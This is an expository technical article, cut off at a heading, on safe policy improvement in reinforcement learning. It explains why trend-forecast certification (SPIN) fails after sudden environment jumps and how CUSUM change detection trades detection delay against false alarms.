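# Detecting sudden environment changes and re-certifying a policy with high confidence

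## Certified policies and environments that jump

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most of its algorithms give no assurance that the behaviour they learn will work, which matters little in a game but a good deal when the program sets insulin doses or spends an advertising budget. Research on safe policy improvement tries to provide that assurance by letting the program replace its current behaviour only if a statistical test shows, with a confidence the user picks in advance, that the replacement is no worse than a behaviour people already trust. The test relies on past data, so the assurance no longer holds if the environment changes abruptly. Restoring it requires detecting the change from the stream of outcomes and running the test again on data collected after the change.

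### Policies, episodes and returns

The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state once the program takes an action in the current one, and a rule for the reward that follows. "Markov" refers to the restriction that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened earlier. A policy, written π, gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. An episode is one complete run of the task, and its return is the total reward earned in it:

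G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, except at γ = 1, where they count in full. Returns vary by chance between episodes, so we measure a policy π by its expected return, or performance, written ρ(π).

A small example can be worked out by hand. Each episode consists of one choice between two actions, A and B, and either succeeds (return 1) or fails (return 0), so a policy's performance is its success rate. Action A succeeds 90% of the time and B 50%. The trusted policy, called the fallback, chooses between them with a fair coin toss, so it succeeds 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of the time. A program that analyzes the fallback's record will eventually propose always choosing A, which would raise the success rate to 90%. But the program has only the record, not the true percentages, so someone has to decide when the record is good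 enough to let the new policy take over.

### The Seldonian template

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives a procedure for that decision. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) extends it to other kinds of machine learning and to any measure of bad behaviour the user defines, and names the framework Seldonian, after a character in Asimov's *Foundation*. For policies, the procedure works as follows.

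1. Split the recorded episodes into a training part and a test part. The 2015 algorithm puts one fifth in the first and four fifths in the second.
2. Search the training part for a single candidate policy that looks good and looks likely to pass the test.
3. Run the safety test: from the test part alone, compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's advantage over the fallback.
4. Deploy the candidate if the bound is at or above zero. Otherwise keep the fallback, gather more episodes and start again.

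Versions differ in what they do after a failed test. The 2015 algorithm returns the message "No Solution Found". *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) explains that this message means the program cannot do what the user asked. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020), the program instead keeps using the existing trusted policy, as in step 4.

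Write D for the data, alg(D) for the policy that the procedure returns, and π₀ for the fallback. In an environment that stays the same from episode to episode, the guarantee is

Pr( ρ(alg(D)) ≥ ρ(π₀) ) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the user accepts, say 0.05. The proof is short. If the procedure returns the fallback, the inequality inside the brackets holds trivially. If it returns a candidate that is in truth worse, then the true advantage is negative while the lower bound is at or above zero, so the bound has failed, and a valid bound fails with probability at most α. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, give essentially this argument for a version that fine-tunes language models.

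The proof depends on the split in step 1, which keeps the data used to choose a candidate separate from the data used to test it. Suppose the program tested two candidates on the same data and deployed whichever passed. Each test can err with probability α, so the pair can err with probability up to 2α. A search through thousands of policies would almost certainly find one that looks better on the data than it really is.

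The probability in the formula is taken only over the random draw of D. If many people ran the procedure on fresh data, at most a fraction α of them would end up with a policy worse than the fallback. This doesn't limit the fraction of *deployed* candidates that are worse. For example, a search that proposed only bad candidates would deploy few of them, but all of those would be worse than the fallback. The guarantee also covers only one round, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of rounds.

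Papers define "no worse" differently. The 2015 algorithm compares the candidate with a fixed number, typically an estimate of the old policy's performance. Chandak and colleagues require a lower bound for the candidate to exceed an upper bound for the fallback, and allot each bound an error of α/2. Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, bound the difference directly. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a looser definition that permits a shortfall, so a policy can meet it without being an improvement.

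### Judging one policy by another's record

The test evaluates the candidate's performance, but the data come from the fallback. Importance weighting corrects for this by multiplying each episode's return by the probability of the recorded actions under the candidate, divided by their probability under the policy β that chose them.

w = π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/β(a₂|s₂) × …

The average of w × G over many episodes then converges to ρ(π). Weighting by w gives more influence to actions the candidate favours and less to those it would avoid.

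Suppose the test part holds 100 episodes from the coin-tossing fallback. The fallback chose action A in 50 of them, of which 45 succeeded, and B in the other 50, of which 25 succeeded. The candidate policy, which has not yet been run, always picks A. Each A-episode gets weight 1/0.5 = 2 and each B-episode gets 0/0.5 = 0, so the candidate's estimated success rate is (45 × 2)/100 = 0.90.

The safety test subtracts the fallback's own return in each episode. A success with A then contributes 2 − 1 = +1, a success with B contributes 0 − 1 = −1, and a failure contributes nothing. The average advantage is (45 − 25)/100 = 0.20. A one-sided t-test at α = 0.05 gives a lower bound of about 0.06, so the candidate passes. With the same proportions in only 40 episodes, the bound is about −0.02, so the fallback stays even though the candidate is just as good.

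The t-test assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Hoeffding's inequality requires only independent outcomes within known limits (here −1 and +1), but it needs more data. On the 100 episodes above, it gives a lower bound of about −0.04, so the candidate would have to wait for a total of 150. Thomas and colleagues call a method quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption like the t-test's. Such an assumption is often harmless. In their simulation of 100,000 trials on a heavily skewed distribution, the error rate of a nominal 5% t-test was below 5% on small samples and approached 5% on large ones. A bound without the assumption never erred, which suggests that it wastes a lot of data.

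Importance weighting has two weaknesses. The first is noise, because the weights multiply along an episode. With ten coin tosses instead of one, the policy "always A" would match the record in one episode out of 1,024, and that episode would have a weight of 1,024. The second is that weighting cannot account for actions missing from the record. Chandak and colleagues therefore require the policy that gathers the data to give every action at least some minimum probability. In the example, once "always A" is running, its record contains no B. Weighting that record to judge the coin toss gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, when the true value is 0.70. An estimate that is too low is cautious when it concerns the candidate, but here it concerns the fallback, so it makes the candidate look better by comparison.

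The measured error rates were well below the proved limits, but the environment did not change in any of these experiments. Thomas and colleagues tested a version that reuses its test data, which their proof does not strictly cover. They saw wrong approvals in fewer than 0.6% of cases on a standard control problem, against an allowed 5%, and none on two other tasks. In 200 simulated trials of insulin dosing for one type of diabetes, Thomas and colleagues' Seldonian algorithm never switched to a policy that made low blood sugar more common, while a comparison algorithm without the safety test often did. Chittepu and colleagues report no unsafe language model in 30 runs with an allowed failure rate of 10%. This is weaker evidence, because 30 runs without a failure would happen about 4% of the time even if the true failure rate were 10%.

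### When the environment jumps

The proof also assumes that the environment does not change. Thomas and colleagues note that predicting the future from old data only works if the future resembles the past, and that the guarantee is otherwise approximate. They add that in a changing environment, assuming a normal distribution may introduce less error than assuming the environment is fixed. That is certainly true in the example, where the choice between the t-test and Hoeffding's inequality moves the lower bound by about a tenth, while a change in the environment can move the true success rate by far more.

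Chandak and colleagues model change by replacing the single Markov decision process with a sequence M₁, M₂, M₃, …, one for each episode. All have the same states and actions, but their transition probabilities and rewards may differ. If the sequence is unrestricted, no guarantee about the next episode is possible, because any policy's performance there could take any value regardless of the data. A guarantee therefore requires some restriction on the sequence, and the literature mostly uses two.

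The first is gradual drift. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), a hidden parameter slowly changes how the environment responds to actions, for instance by following a noisy sine wave. A robot's motor and battery wear in this way. Methods that fit a trend to past performance and extrapolate it suit this case.

The other is the piecewise-stationary environment, which stays fixed for a stretch, then jumps to a new fixed form at an unknown time. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, define it by a list of change-points ν₁ < ν₂ < …, each the first episode of a new stretch. Between consecutive change-points, every reward and transition probability stays the same, and at each change-point at least one of them changes. The jump can be any size. Chandak and colleagues mention a robot that suffers physical damage, gets new sensors,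 or faces a completely new task. A jump also doesn't have to make the current policy perform worse. In *A Modularized Framework for Piecewise-Stationary Restless Bandits* (2026), which concerns repeated choice among several options, any shift in a single option's average reward counts as a jump, even if the current policy never picks that option.

Neither the drift model nor the piecewise model, in which the environment jumps between fixed stretches, is a special case of the other in any useful sense. Slow drift changes the environment a little in every episode, so every episode would count as a change-point and there would be no fixed stretch to learn from. A single large jump exceeds any reasonable limit on the speed of drift. Gerogiannis and colleagues could not apply the known limits on learning under drift to jumps, so they had to derive new ones. They also cite results from simpler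 decision problems in which algorithms built for jumps coped well with drift, so the piecewise model may be useful somewhat beyond the environments that strictly fit it. It is especially convenient for certification because the environment stays fixed after a jump, so new episodes all provide evidence about the same environment.

Suppose the environment in this example jumps at some episode, without notice, and the two actions' success rates swap, so that A now succeeds 50% of the time and B 90%. "Always A", by then the deployed policy, drops from 90% to 50%. The coin toss stays at 70% because it picks both actions equally often. A policy that picks B three times in four does better in the new environment, succeeding 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80% of the time.

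| Policy | Chance of picking A | Success before the change | Success after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Fallback | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Replacement | 25% | 60% | 80% |

The replacement lies halfway between the fallback and "always B", although "always B" would do even better, at 90%. Thomas and colleagues confine the early search to such blends because, with a small training set, a program tends to choose extreme policies that then fail the safety test. A blend also keeps both actions in the record.

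In the first of four stages after the change, the change is undetected and "always A" runs on a certificate that no longer holds, with 20 fewer successes per 100 episodes than the fallback. The possible error at this stage is detecting the change too late. Some delay is unavoidable, since even a policy that succeeds 90% of the time occasionally fails three times in a row without any change in the environment.

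The alarm comes next, when a running score of recent outcomes crosses a threshold. The error at this stage is a false alarm, in which the program replaces a 90% policy with a 70% one although nothing has changed. In this example, a false alarm does as much harm per episode as a missed change. A threshold that makes false alarms rarer also leaves real changes undetected for longer.

During the fallback stage, the coin toss runs while new data come in. The danger is that people trust the fallback because of its record before the environment changed, but the theory doesn't guarantee that a trusted policy will perform as well after a jump. The example simply assumes that the fallback's success rate stays at 70%. Waiting also means 10 fewer successes per 100 episodes than the replacement would achieve.

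The replacement is re-certified once it passes the safety test on data judged to come from after the change. As with any certificate, it can still be worse than the fallback with probability up to α, and the next jump will void the new certificate too. Misjudging which data come from after the change can also lead to a wrong certification. If more than half of the coin-toss episodes in the test data were older than the change, "always A" would again appear to beat the fallback, and with enough such episodes it would pass the test even though its true success rate is 50%.

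## Why a sudden change defeats a trend forecast

A safety test that averages over all past episodes adjusts slowly to any change, because old episodes count as much as new ones. One remedy is to fit a trend to each policy's past performance and test the performance it predicts for the next episodes. SPIN, the algorithm that Chandak and colleagues propose for changing environments, works this way. It works fairly well when change is gradual, but after a jump its forecasts can be off by more than the difference between the two policies being compared.

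### How SPIN makes a forecast

SPIN keeps the Seldonian template and changes only how the program estimates performance. After k episodes, the program estimates the performance of any policy π as follows.

1. For each past episode i, use importance weighting to estimate the return π would have earned in it. This gives one noisy number Yᵢ per episode.
2. Fit a curve to these numbers by least squares, with the episode number as the only input.
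3. Extend the curve to a future episode, k + δ, and take its height there as the forecast.
4. Put a confidence interval around the forecast with the wild bootstrap, a resampling technique that estimates how much the forecast would vary if the noise had come out differently.
5. Deploy the candidate only if the lower end of its interval lies above the upper end of the fallback's.

In symbols, the forecast is

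φ(k+δ) (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Y

where φ(i) is a short list of functions of the episode number and Φ stacks these lists for all past episodes. For a straight line, φ(i) = (1, i). If φ(i) is just the number 1, the curve is horizontal and the forecast is the plain average, so the ordinary safety test is a special case.

The forecasting part comes from *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020), which calls it Prognosticator and uses it without a safety test. The paper points out that the forecast is a weighted sum of past returns in which some weights are negative. If a straight line is fitted to 100 episodes and extended to episode 101, the weights rise evenly from −0.02 on episode 1 to +0.04 on episode 100, crossing zero at episode 34. A good return in an early episode therefore lowers the forecast. This makes sense if performance changes steadily,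 since a policy that did well early on and worse later is probably still declining.

### The smoothness assumption

SPIN's guarantee requires that every policy's performance follow a curve of the chosen kind. Formally, for every policy π there must be fixed coefficients w such that, in every episode i up to the one being forecast,

ρ(π, Mᵢ) = φ(i)w + ξᵢ

where Mᵢ is the environment in episode i and the noise terms ξᵢ are independent with mean zero. The size of the noise may vary from episode to episode. If this holds, if the recorded episodes are independent, and if the policies that gathered them gave every action some minimum probability, the interval contains the true future performance with a probability that approaches 1 − α as the record grows. Chandak and colleagues prove this for curves built from sines and cosines (a Fourier basis). It is a statement about the limit, and they acknowledge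 that bootstrap intervals have no guaranteed coverage on a finite record.

It may seem odd to make an assumption about performance when the thing that changes is the environment. The more usual approach is to limit how much the transition probabilities and rewards can change between episodes. Suppose the transition probabilities from any state and action change by at most ε_P in total, and average rewards by at most ε_R. Then, as Chandak and colleagues prove, no policy's performance changes by more than

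L = γR_max ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

from one episode to the next, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The proof splits the change in performance into a part due to different rewards and a part due to visiting different states, and bounds each.

L can be very large. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and ε_P = 0.01, the first term alone is 99, while performance can only lie between −100 and 100. Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the bound holds with equality, but it sets γ = 0, which removes the first term, so it shows only that the second term cannot be improved. Actual changes in performance can still come fairly close to the first term. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step of a very long episode, and the environment then changes so that each step has a 0.5% chance of leading to a state that gives a reward of −1 from then on. The transition probabilities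 change by a total of 0.01, and the policy's performance drops from 100 to about 34. A tiny change in the environment can thus cause a jump in performance, which is why SPIN's assumption concerns performance directly.

Chandak and colleagues designed SPIN for smooth, gradual change. A jump violates that assumption, and they warn that they cannot ensure SPIN's safety when the series of performances has jumps or breaks. The earlier Prognosticator paper also excludes jumps and mentions break-point detection as a possible extension.

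In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) class Prognosticator as a method for abrupt change. They describe the data as falling into periods, each with a fixed environment, and the environment may jump between periods. But the method fits one smooth curve across all the periods. Despite the label, Shimizu and colleagues agree that it handles jumps poorly, since they say that a simple regression on the period number leads to substantial bias.

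### What the simulations tested

The main evidence for SPIN comes from a simulated recommender system in which a user's interest in each product rises and falls in a seasonal cycle. A speed setting controls how fast the cycle runs, and at speed 0 nothing changes. The fallback is close to optimal for the starting environment. Chandak and colleagues ran each of 1,000 combinations of settings ten times at each speed and counted how often SPIN used a policy worse than the fallback. The allowed rate was 5%.

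| Percentage of unsafe policies | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, data split evenly between search and test | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Safety test that assumes a fixed environment | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Trend forecast without a safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The trend forecast reduces errors a lot when the environment drifts, provided the safety test stays in place. The test that assumes a fixed environment performed worst when change was slowest. Chandak and colleagues explain that faster cycles make the returns more variable, which widens the intervals, so the program sticks with the fallback more often. When drift is slow, the intervals stay narrow even though the conclusions are wrong.

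SPIN itself went slightly over the 5% limit at the two higher speeds. The experiment departed from the theory in several ways that could explain this. The records were finite, the program reused test data from one round to the next, and many of the curves were deliberately too simple to follow the true trend. When nothing changed (speed 0), SPIN's average gain over the fallback was 0.62 on the paper's normalized scale, compared with 0.85 for the simpler test. At speed 1, SPIN gained more than the simpler test, 0.28 compared with 0.12.

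These results all concern smooth change. A higher speed means a faster cycle, and even speed 3 involves no jump. In the other test, a simulated diabetes patient, the body's parameters oscillated between two known configurations. The true performance trend there may not fit SPIN's curves exactly, but SPIN still kept its error rate near 5%, so it tolerates some misfit. The results don't show how SPIN behaves when performance drops suddenly from one episode to the next.

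### A straight line through a jump

Economists have studied this kind of failure for decades. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) review this research and conclude that structural breaks, especially shifts in the average level, cause forecasts to fail, while a wrong model rarely does so by itself. For most policies, the swap of success rates in the two-action example is such a shift.

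The problem is easiest to see without noise. Suppose the program knows the exact success rate of "always A" in each of the last 100 episodes. The rate is 0.9 until the jump and 0.5 after it. The program fits a straight line to these rates and uses it to forecast the rate in episode 101, where the true rate is 0.5.

| Episodes since the fall | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
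| 20 | 0.63 | +0.13 |
| 33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

At first the forecast is too high, because the line is still fitted to 90 old episodes as well as the new ones. The forecast then falls and happens to be exactly right after 33 episodes. Later it is too low, because the line slopes steeply downward and extending it predicts a further decline, although the success rate has been steady since the jump.

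For a long record, the error has a simple form. If performance jumps from a to b, and a share f of the record comes from after the jump, then

forecast − b ≈ (a − b)(1 − f)(1 − 3f)

The forecast's error depends on the share of recorded episodes that come from the new environment, and hardly at all on their number. The error is zero when a third of the episodes are new and again when all of them are. A longer record from the old environment therefore makes the error last longer. After 10,000 old episodes, it would take about 5,000 new ones for the forecast to cross the true value. The forecast would then become wrong again, and because SPIN keeps all its data, that error would fade only gradually.

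An upward jump causes the opposite error, a forecast that is too high. If the success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 halfway through the 100 episodes, the trend line forecasts a rate of about 1.00, which would mean the policy almost never fails, when the true rate is 0.90.

### How the errors lead to a wrong approval

In the running example, the coin-tossing fallback succeeds 70% of the time before and after the jump, so its forecast is correct. The forecast for "always A" stays above 70% for the first 13 episodes after the jump. During those episodes, a program comparing the two forecasts would approve "always A" again, even though that policy now succeeds only 50% of the time. The trend line is still better than a plain average over the same 100 episodes, which would lead to this mistake for 49 episodes.

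The later error can do harm when it affects the fallback. Suppose the fallback is "always A", whose success rate has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, and the candidate is "always B", whose success rate has stayed at 0.45. Fifty episodes after the fall, the forecasts are 0.40 for the fallback and 0.45 for the candidate. The program switches to the worse policy because the forecast extends the fallback's decline. An upward jump can have the same result by making the candidate's forecast too high. If B's success rate has risen from 0.5 to 0.9 while the fallback's has stayed at 0.95, the candidate's forecast is 1.00 and the program switches to it.

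A jump doesn't affect the comparison between two policies if it changes both success rates by the same amount. The weights in the forecast depend only on the episode numbers, so they are the same for both policies, and the difference between the two forecasts equals the forecast of the difference. If A falls from 0.9 to 0.7 and B from 0.5 to 0.3, "always A" beats the coin toss by 0.20 both before and after. Both forecasts are wrong by the same amount, so the program still ranks the policies correctly. The errors don't cancel if the program compares one forecast with a fixed number, such as the fallback's old success rate. They also don't fully cancel if the jump changes which policy is better, because such a jump changes the two success rates by different amounts.

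### Why the confidence interval does not help

When the curve fits poorly, SPIN's interval may not widen enough to include the truth, because it measures random scatter around the curve. According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), the wild bootstrap allows the errors to have different variances but requires each of them to have mean zero. A missed jump leaves errors whose means are not zero.

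When the fall comes halfway through the record, the fitted line lies above the data for the first 17 episodes, below it for the next 33, above it for another 33 and below it for the last 17. Independent noise would almost never produce such long runs. The wild bootstrap flips the sign of each error at random, which destroys this pattern, so it treats the errors as ordinary scatter. In the noiseless example, the resulting 95% interval around the forecast of 0.40 is roughly 0.37 to 0.43, well below the true rate of 0.50.

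Spokoiny and Zhilova (2015), in *Bootstrap confidence sets under model misspecification*, prove a more general result about a related technique, the multiplier bootstrap. When the model is badly wrong, the confidence sets become wider than they need to be. They reliably contain the best-fitting version of the wrong model, but not necessarily the true value. In this example, the best-fitting version is the line that forecasts 0.40.

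Real outcomes are noisy, and with only 100 episodes the noise often makes the interval so wide that no candidate passes. More data remove this protection because they narrow the interval without correcting the forecast. Suppose there are 10,000 coin-toss episodes, the last 500 of them from after the fall. The forecast for "always A" is about 0.82, with a lower bound of about 0.78. That is above the coin toss's upper bound of about 0.72, so "always A" passes even though its true success rate is 0.50.

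A program could look for the long runs of errors as a warning sign. Chandak and colleagues recommend that users check the assumption with a goodness-of-fit test before applying SPIN, and ask in their summary whether such tests could warn the user automatically. SPIN has no such check built in, and any check would need some episodes from after the jump to detect it.

### More flexible curves and shorter windows

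SPIN normally fits sines and cosines instead of a straight line. With enough of them, the curve can follow a past step fairly closely, but the forecast depends on the curve's behavior beyond the data. If the longest wave has a period as long as the record, the curve has the same height at episode 101 as at episode 1, so the program predicts a return to the old environment. With five pairs of sine and cosine terms and the fall at episode 50, the forecast is about 0.72, while the true value is 0.50. This prediction would be sensible for a seasonal cycle of that length. A longer period avoids the exact repetition, but the data then don't determine where the curve goes after the record ends.

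Shimizu and colleagues use the calendar more directly. To predict performance on a future Saturday, for example, their estimator gives extra weight to data from past Saturdays. This can anticipate a jump that recurs on a known schedule if the record already contains examples, but not a jump that has never happened before.

The alternative is to discard old data. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by generating artificial monthly series of 144 observations and adding a single large shift in level at various positions, leaving everything else the same. A neural network that used only the last 18 observations was almost unaffected by a shift before that window and strongly affected by one inside it. An exponential smoothing method fitted to the whole series lost a little accuracy from any shift at least six observations back. This suggests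 that using old data does not by itself ruin a forecast. Exponential smoothing lets the level adjust as new observations arrive, whereas a fixed curve has to fit the old and new levels with the same coefficients. However, these tests measured forecast accuracy, and a forecast that is accurate on average doesn't provide a certificate.

Shortening the window can turn a straight-line forecast that is too high into one that is too low. Ten episodes after the fall, a line through the last 100 episodes forecasts 0.75, while a line through the last 20, half of which came after the fall, forecasts 0.38. Only a window that starts at or after the jump removes the bias. With ten episodes of actual successes and failures, the forecast from such a line has a standard error of about 0.34. A plain average of the same ten has a standard error of 0.16, because the environment has stopped changing and fitting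 a trend wastes data.

The program could try to choose the window from the data. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) works through a case with 250 observations before a break and 250 after it. The gap between the average over all 500 and the average over the recent 250 is half the difference between the old and new levels. If the square of this gap exceeds a threshold, the method discards the longer window. If the break is too small to exceed the threshold, the method keeps the old data.

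*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that including data from before a break can be optimal for forecasting, because the reduction in variance can outweigh the added bias. But the safety test behind a certificate is meant to keep its error rate below a limit, and a bias that barely affects the average forecast error can still push that rate over the limit.

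### What no method can guarantee

Better curves or windows cannot solve the problem for the first episode after a jump. Two environments can be identical through episode k and then differ. In the first, A keeps succeeding 90% of the time and B 50%. In the second, the rates swap at episode k + 1. The program must choose its policy for episode k + 1 from the record of the first k episodes, which cannot show which environment it is in.

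The record has the same probability distribution in both environments, so any program, even one that makes random choices, deploys "always A" with the same probability q in both. In the second environment, "always A" is worse than the coin toss, so keeping the error rate within α requires q ≤ α. The program therefore also deploys "always A" with probability at most α in the first environment, where that policy would be an improvement. With α = 0.05, a program that guarantees safety against every possible jump must forgo the improvement at least 95% of the time, however long its record.

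Always running the fallback satisfies the guarantee but doesn't ensure any particular level of performance. If the two environments differed in whether both actions stop working at episode k + 1, the same argument would show that no policy could guarantee, say, 60% success.

The argument weakens only gradually as new episodes arrive. Suppose the program runs "always A" and knows that the swap either happened at episode k + 1 or didn't happen at all. Suppose also that it is allowed to abandon the policy in at most 5% of cases where nothing has changed. The best possible test would miss a real swap 75% of the time after one new episode and about 32% of the time after five. A program that doesn't know when the swap might have happened will do worse. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that temporary safety violations may occur when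 the environment changes faster than the agent can adapt. Limiting the harm in those episodes requires precautions that are in place before any alarm.

If an environment stays fixed after each jump, the first episodes after a jump have no safety guarantee, but a program that detects that they no longer match the old record can stop relying on it. A reviewer of Chandak and colleagues' paper concluded that safety is only possible with a smooth transition between environments, which is too strong for this case.

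## The cumulative-sum test and the price of fewer false alarms

A program that runs "always A" receives only a sequence of successes and failures. To detect a jump, it has to test whether recent failures are too frequent to be bad luck, even though the episode in which any jump occurred is unknown. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which Page proposed in 1954 for industrial quality control, does this with one running number. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) contrasts CUSUM with Shewhart's older control charts, which test each measurement separately. Such a chart would be of little use here because a policy that succeeds 90% of the time fails in one episode out of ten even without a jump.

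### Adding up the evidence

The basic test requires someone to specify the success rates before and after the change, although later tests relax this. For "always A" they are 0.9 and 0.5. The evidence that one outcome provides for the new rate is its log-likelihood ratio:

ℓ = log( probability of the outcome after the change / probability before it )

With natural logarithms, a failure counts log(0.5/0.1) = +1.61 and a success counts log(0.5/0.9) = −0.59. The program adds these numbers up and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

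W₀ = 0,  Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ)

The test raises an alarm at the first episode where Wₙ reaches a threshold h. In the run below, h is 6.91 and the success rates swap at episode 6 (S = success, F = failure).

| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | S | S | F | S | S | F | S | F | F | S | F | F |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 2.04 | 1.46 | 3.06 | 4.67 | 4.09 | 5.70 | 7.31 |

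The isolated failure in episode 3 raises the score, and two successes then reverse most of the increase. The alarm comes in episode 12, the seventh episode of the new environment. This is quicker than usual because five of those seven episodes failed, instead of the expected three or four. Starting from zero, three failures in a row would raise the score to only 4.83, too low for an alarm, while five in a row would raise it to 8.05.

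The score falls on average before the change and rises after it. At a success rate of 0.9, the average step is 0.9 × (−0.59) + 0.1 × 1.61 = −0.37. At 0.5, it is 0.5 × (−0.59) + 0.5 × 1.61 = +0.51. The second number is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, written D, which is the average evidence per episode once the change has happened:

D = Σ p₁(x) log( p₁(x) / p₀(x) )

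Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of outcome x before and after the change. Whenever the two distributions differ, D is positive and the average step before the change is negative. These signs are guaranteed only if the specified distributions are correct. If A's success rate fell only to 0.8, the average step in this test would still be −0.15, and the score would keep returning to zero.

The reset keeps a long good record from hiding a change. Without it, the total after 1,000 episodes at 90% would be about −370, and the program would need about 720 episodes in the new environment to get back to zero. With the reset, Wₙ is the largest total from any possible starting episode to the present, so the program considers every possible change-point at once while storing only one number.

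### How often the alarm is false

Even if nothing changes, an unlucky run of failures will eventually push the score over the threshold. The probability of a false alarm over unlimited time is therefore 1, so it isn't a useful measure. Statisticians instead use the average run length, which is the expected number of episodes until the first alarm when nothing changes. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) calls a test valid if its false-alarm rate stays at or below a level that the user picks.

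People who deploy a policy for T episodes may care more about the chance of a false alarm during those episodes. For a test with average run length A, it is approximately

Pr(false alarm within T episodes) ≈ 1 − exp(−T/A)

With an average run length of A = 1,000 episodes between false alarms, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 10% over 100 episodes and 63% over 1,000. Keeping that probability to 5% over 1,000 episodes requires an average run length of about 19,500.

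The formula works for CUSUM because the test starts afresh each time the score returns to zero. In the example, with h = 6.91 and no change, each run from a fresh start lasts 1.5 episodes on average, and about one run in 5,000 ends in an alarm. Because the runs are short and rarely end in an alarm, the chance of an alarm in the next episode hardly depends on how long the program has already waited, which is the defining property of the exponential distribution. Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, prove that the waiting time approaches this distribution as the threshold grows, for a class of tests that includes CUSUM. The result covers scores whose next value depends only on the present one and which settle into a stable pattern when nothing changes.

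*Asymptotic Exponentiality of the First Exit Time of the Shiryaev-Roberts Diffusion* (2017) concludes that the average run length fully measures false-alarm risk when the time to a false alarm is exponentially distributed, since an exponential distribution has no other parameter. It attributes this argument to Pollak and Tartakovsky. The argument doesn't apply to every test. Suppose a test tosses a coin before it begins and, depending on the result, raises an alarm in either episode 1 or episode 2,000. Its average run length is about 1,000, but it has a 50% chance of a false alarm in the first episode. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) describes a stricter requirement, due to Lai, that excludes such tests by limiting the probability of a false alarm in every window of m successive observations.

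Conversely, a limit α on the chance of a false alarm in each episode guarantees an average run length of at least 1/α if the episodes are independent. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that the average run length is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2 however the episodes depend on one another. With α = 0.001, dropping the independence assumption lowers the guaranteed average from 1,000 episodes to about 500.

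The formula can also fail because its assumption of "no change" is unrealistic. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applies a related test to patients after a heart attack. At a threshold with an average run length of about 1,203 measurements, the formula predicts an alarm within 60 measurements for 5% of patients whose potassium level stays stable, but the test raised one for 23% of survivors. The paper attributes the excess to smaller changes in survivors' levels. A wrong model of the stable state could also produce it, and the alarm count alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

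### Two definitions of the worst delay

The delay after a jump depends partly on what the score happens to be when the jump comes. In the run above, the score was 0.43 when the rates swapped, which gave the test a small head start. Since nobody knows when the jump will come or what the score will be then, the delay is usually measured in the worst case. Here ν is the change-point, τ is the episode of the alarm, and the delay includes the alarm episode.

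Lorden's delay is the largest average delay over all change-points and all possible outcomes before the change:

largest value of E[ (τ − ν + 1)⁺ | ν, outcomes before ν ]

The ⁺ means that a false alarm before the change counts as zero delay. Pollak's delay averages over those earlier outcomes, provided they have not already caused an alarm, and takes the worst case only over the change-point:

largest value of E[ τ − ν + 1 | ν, τ ≥ ν ]

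Pollak's delay never exceeds Lorden's. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008) traces the difference to what the time of the change may depend on. Pollak's definition suits a change whose timing is unrelated to the observed outcomes, such as a sensor that breaks at random. Lorden's also covers an opponent who watches the outcomes and causes the change at the worst moment for the detector.

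For CUSUM, the two definitions give the same number. The worst moment for a change is when the score is zero, and the score is always zero before the first episode. A simulation can therefore measure the worst-case delay by placing the change at the start.

### Why the threshold is log A

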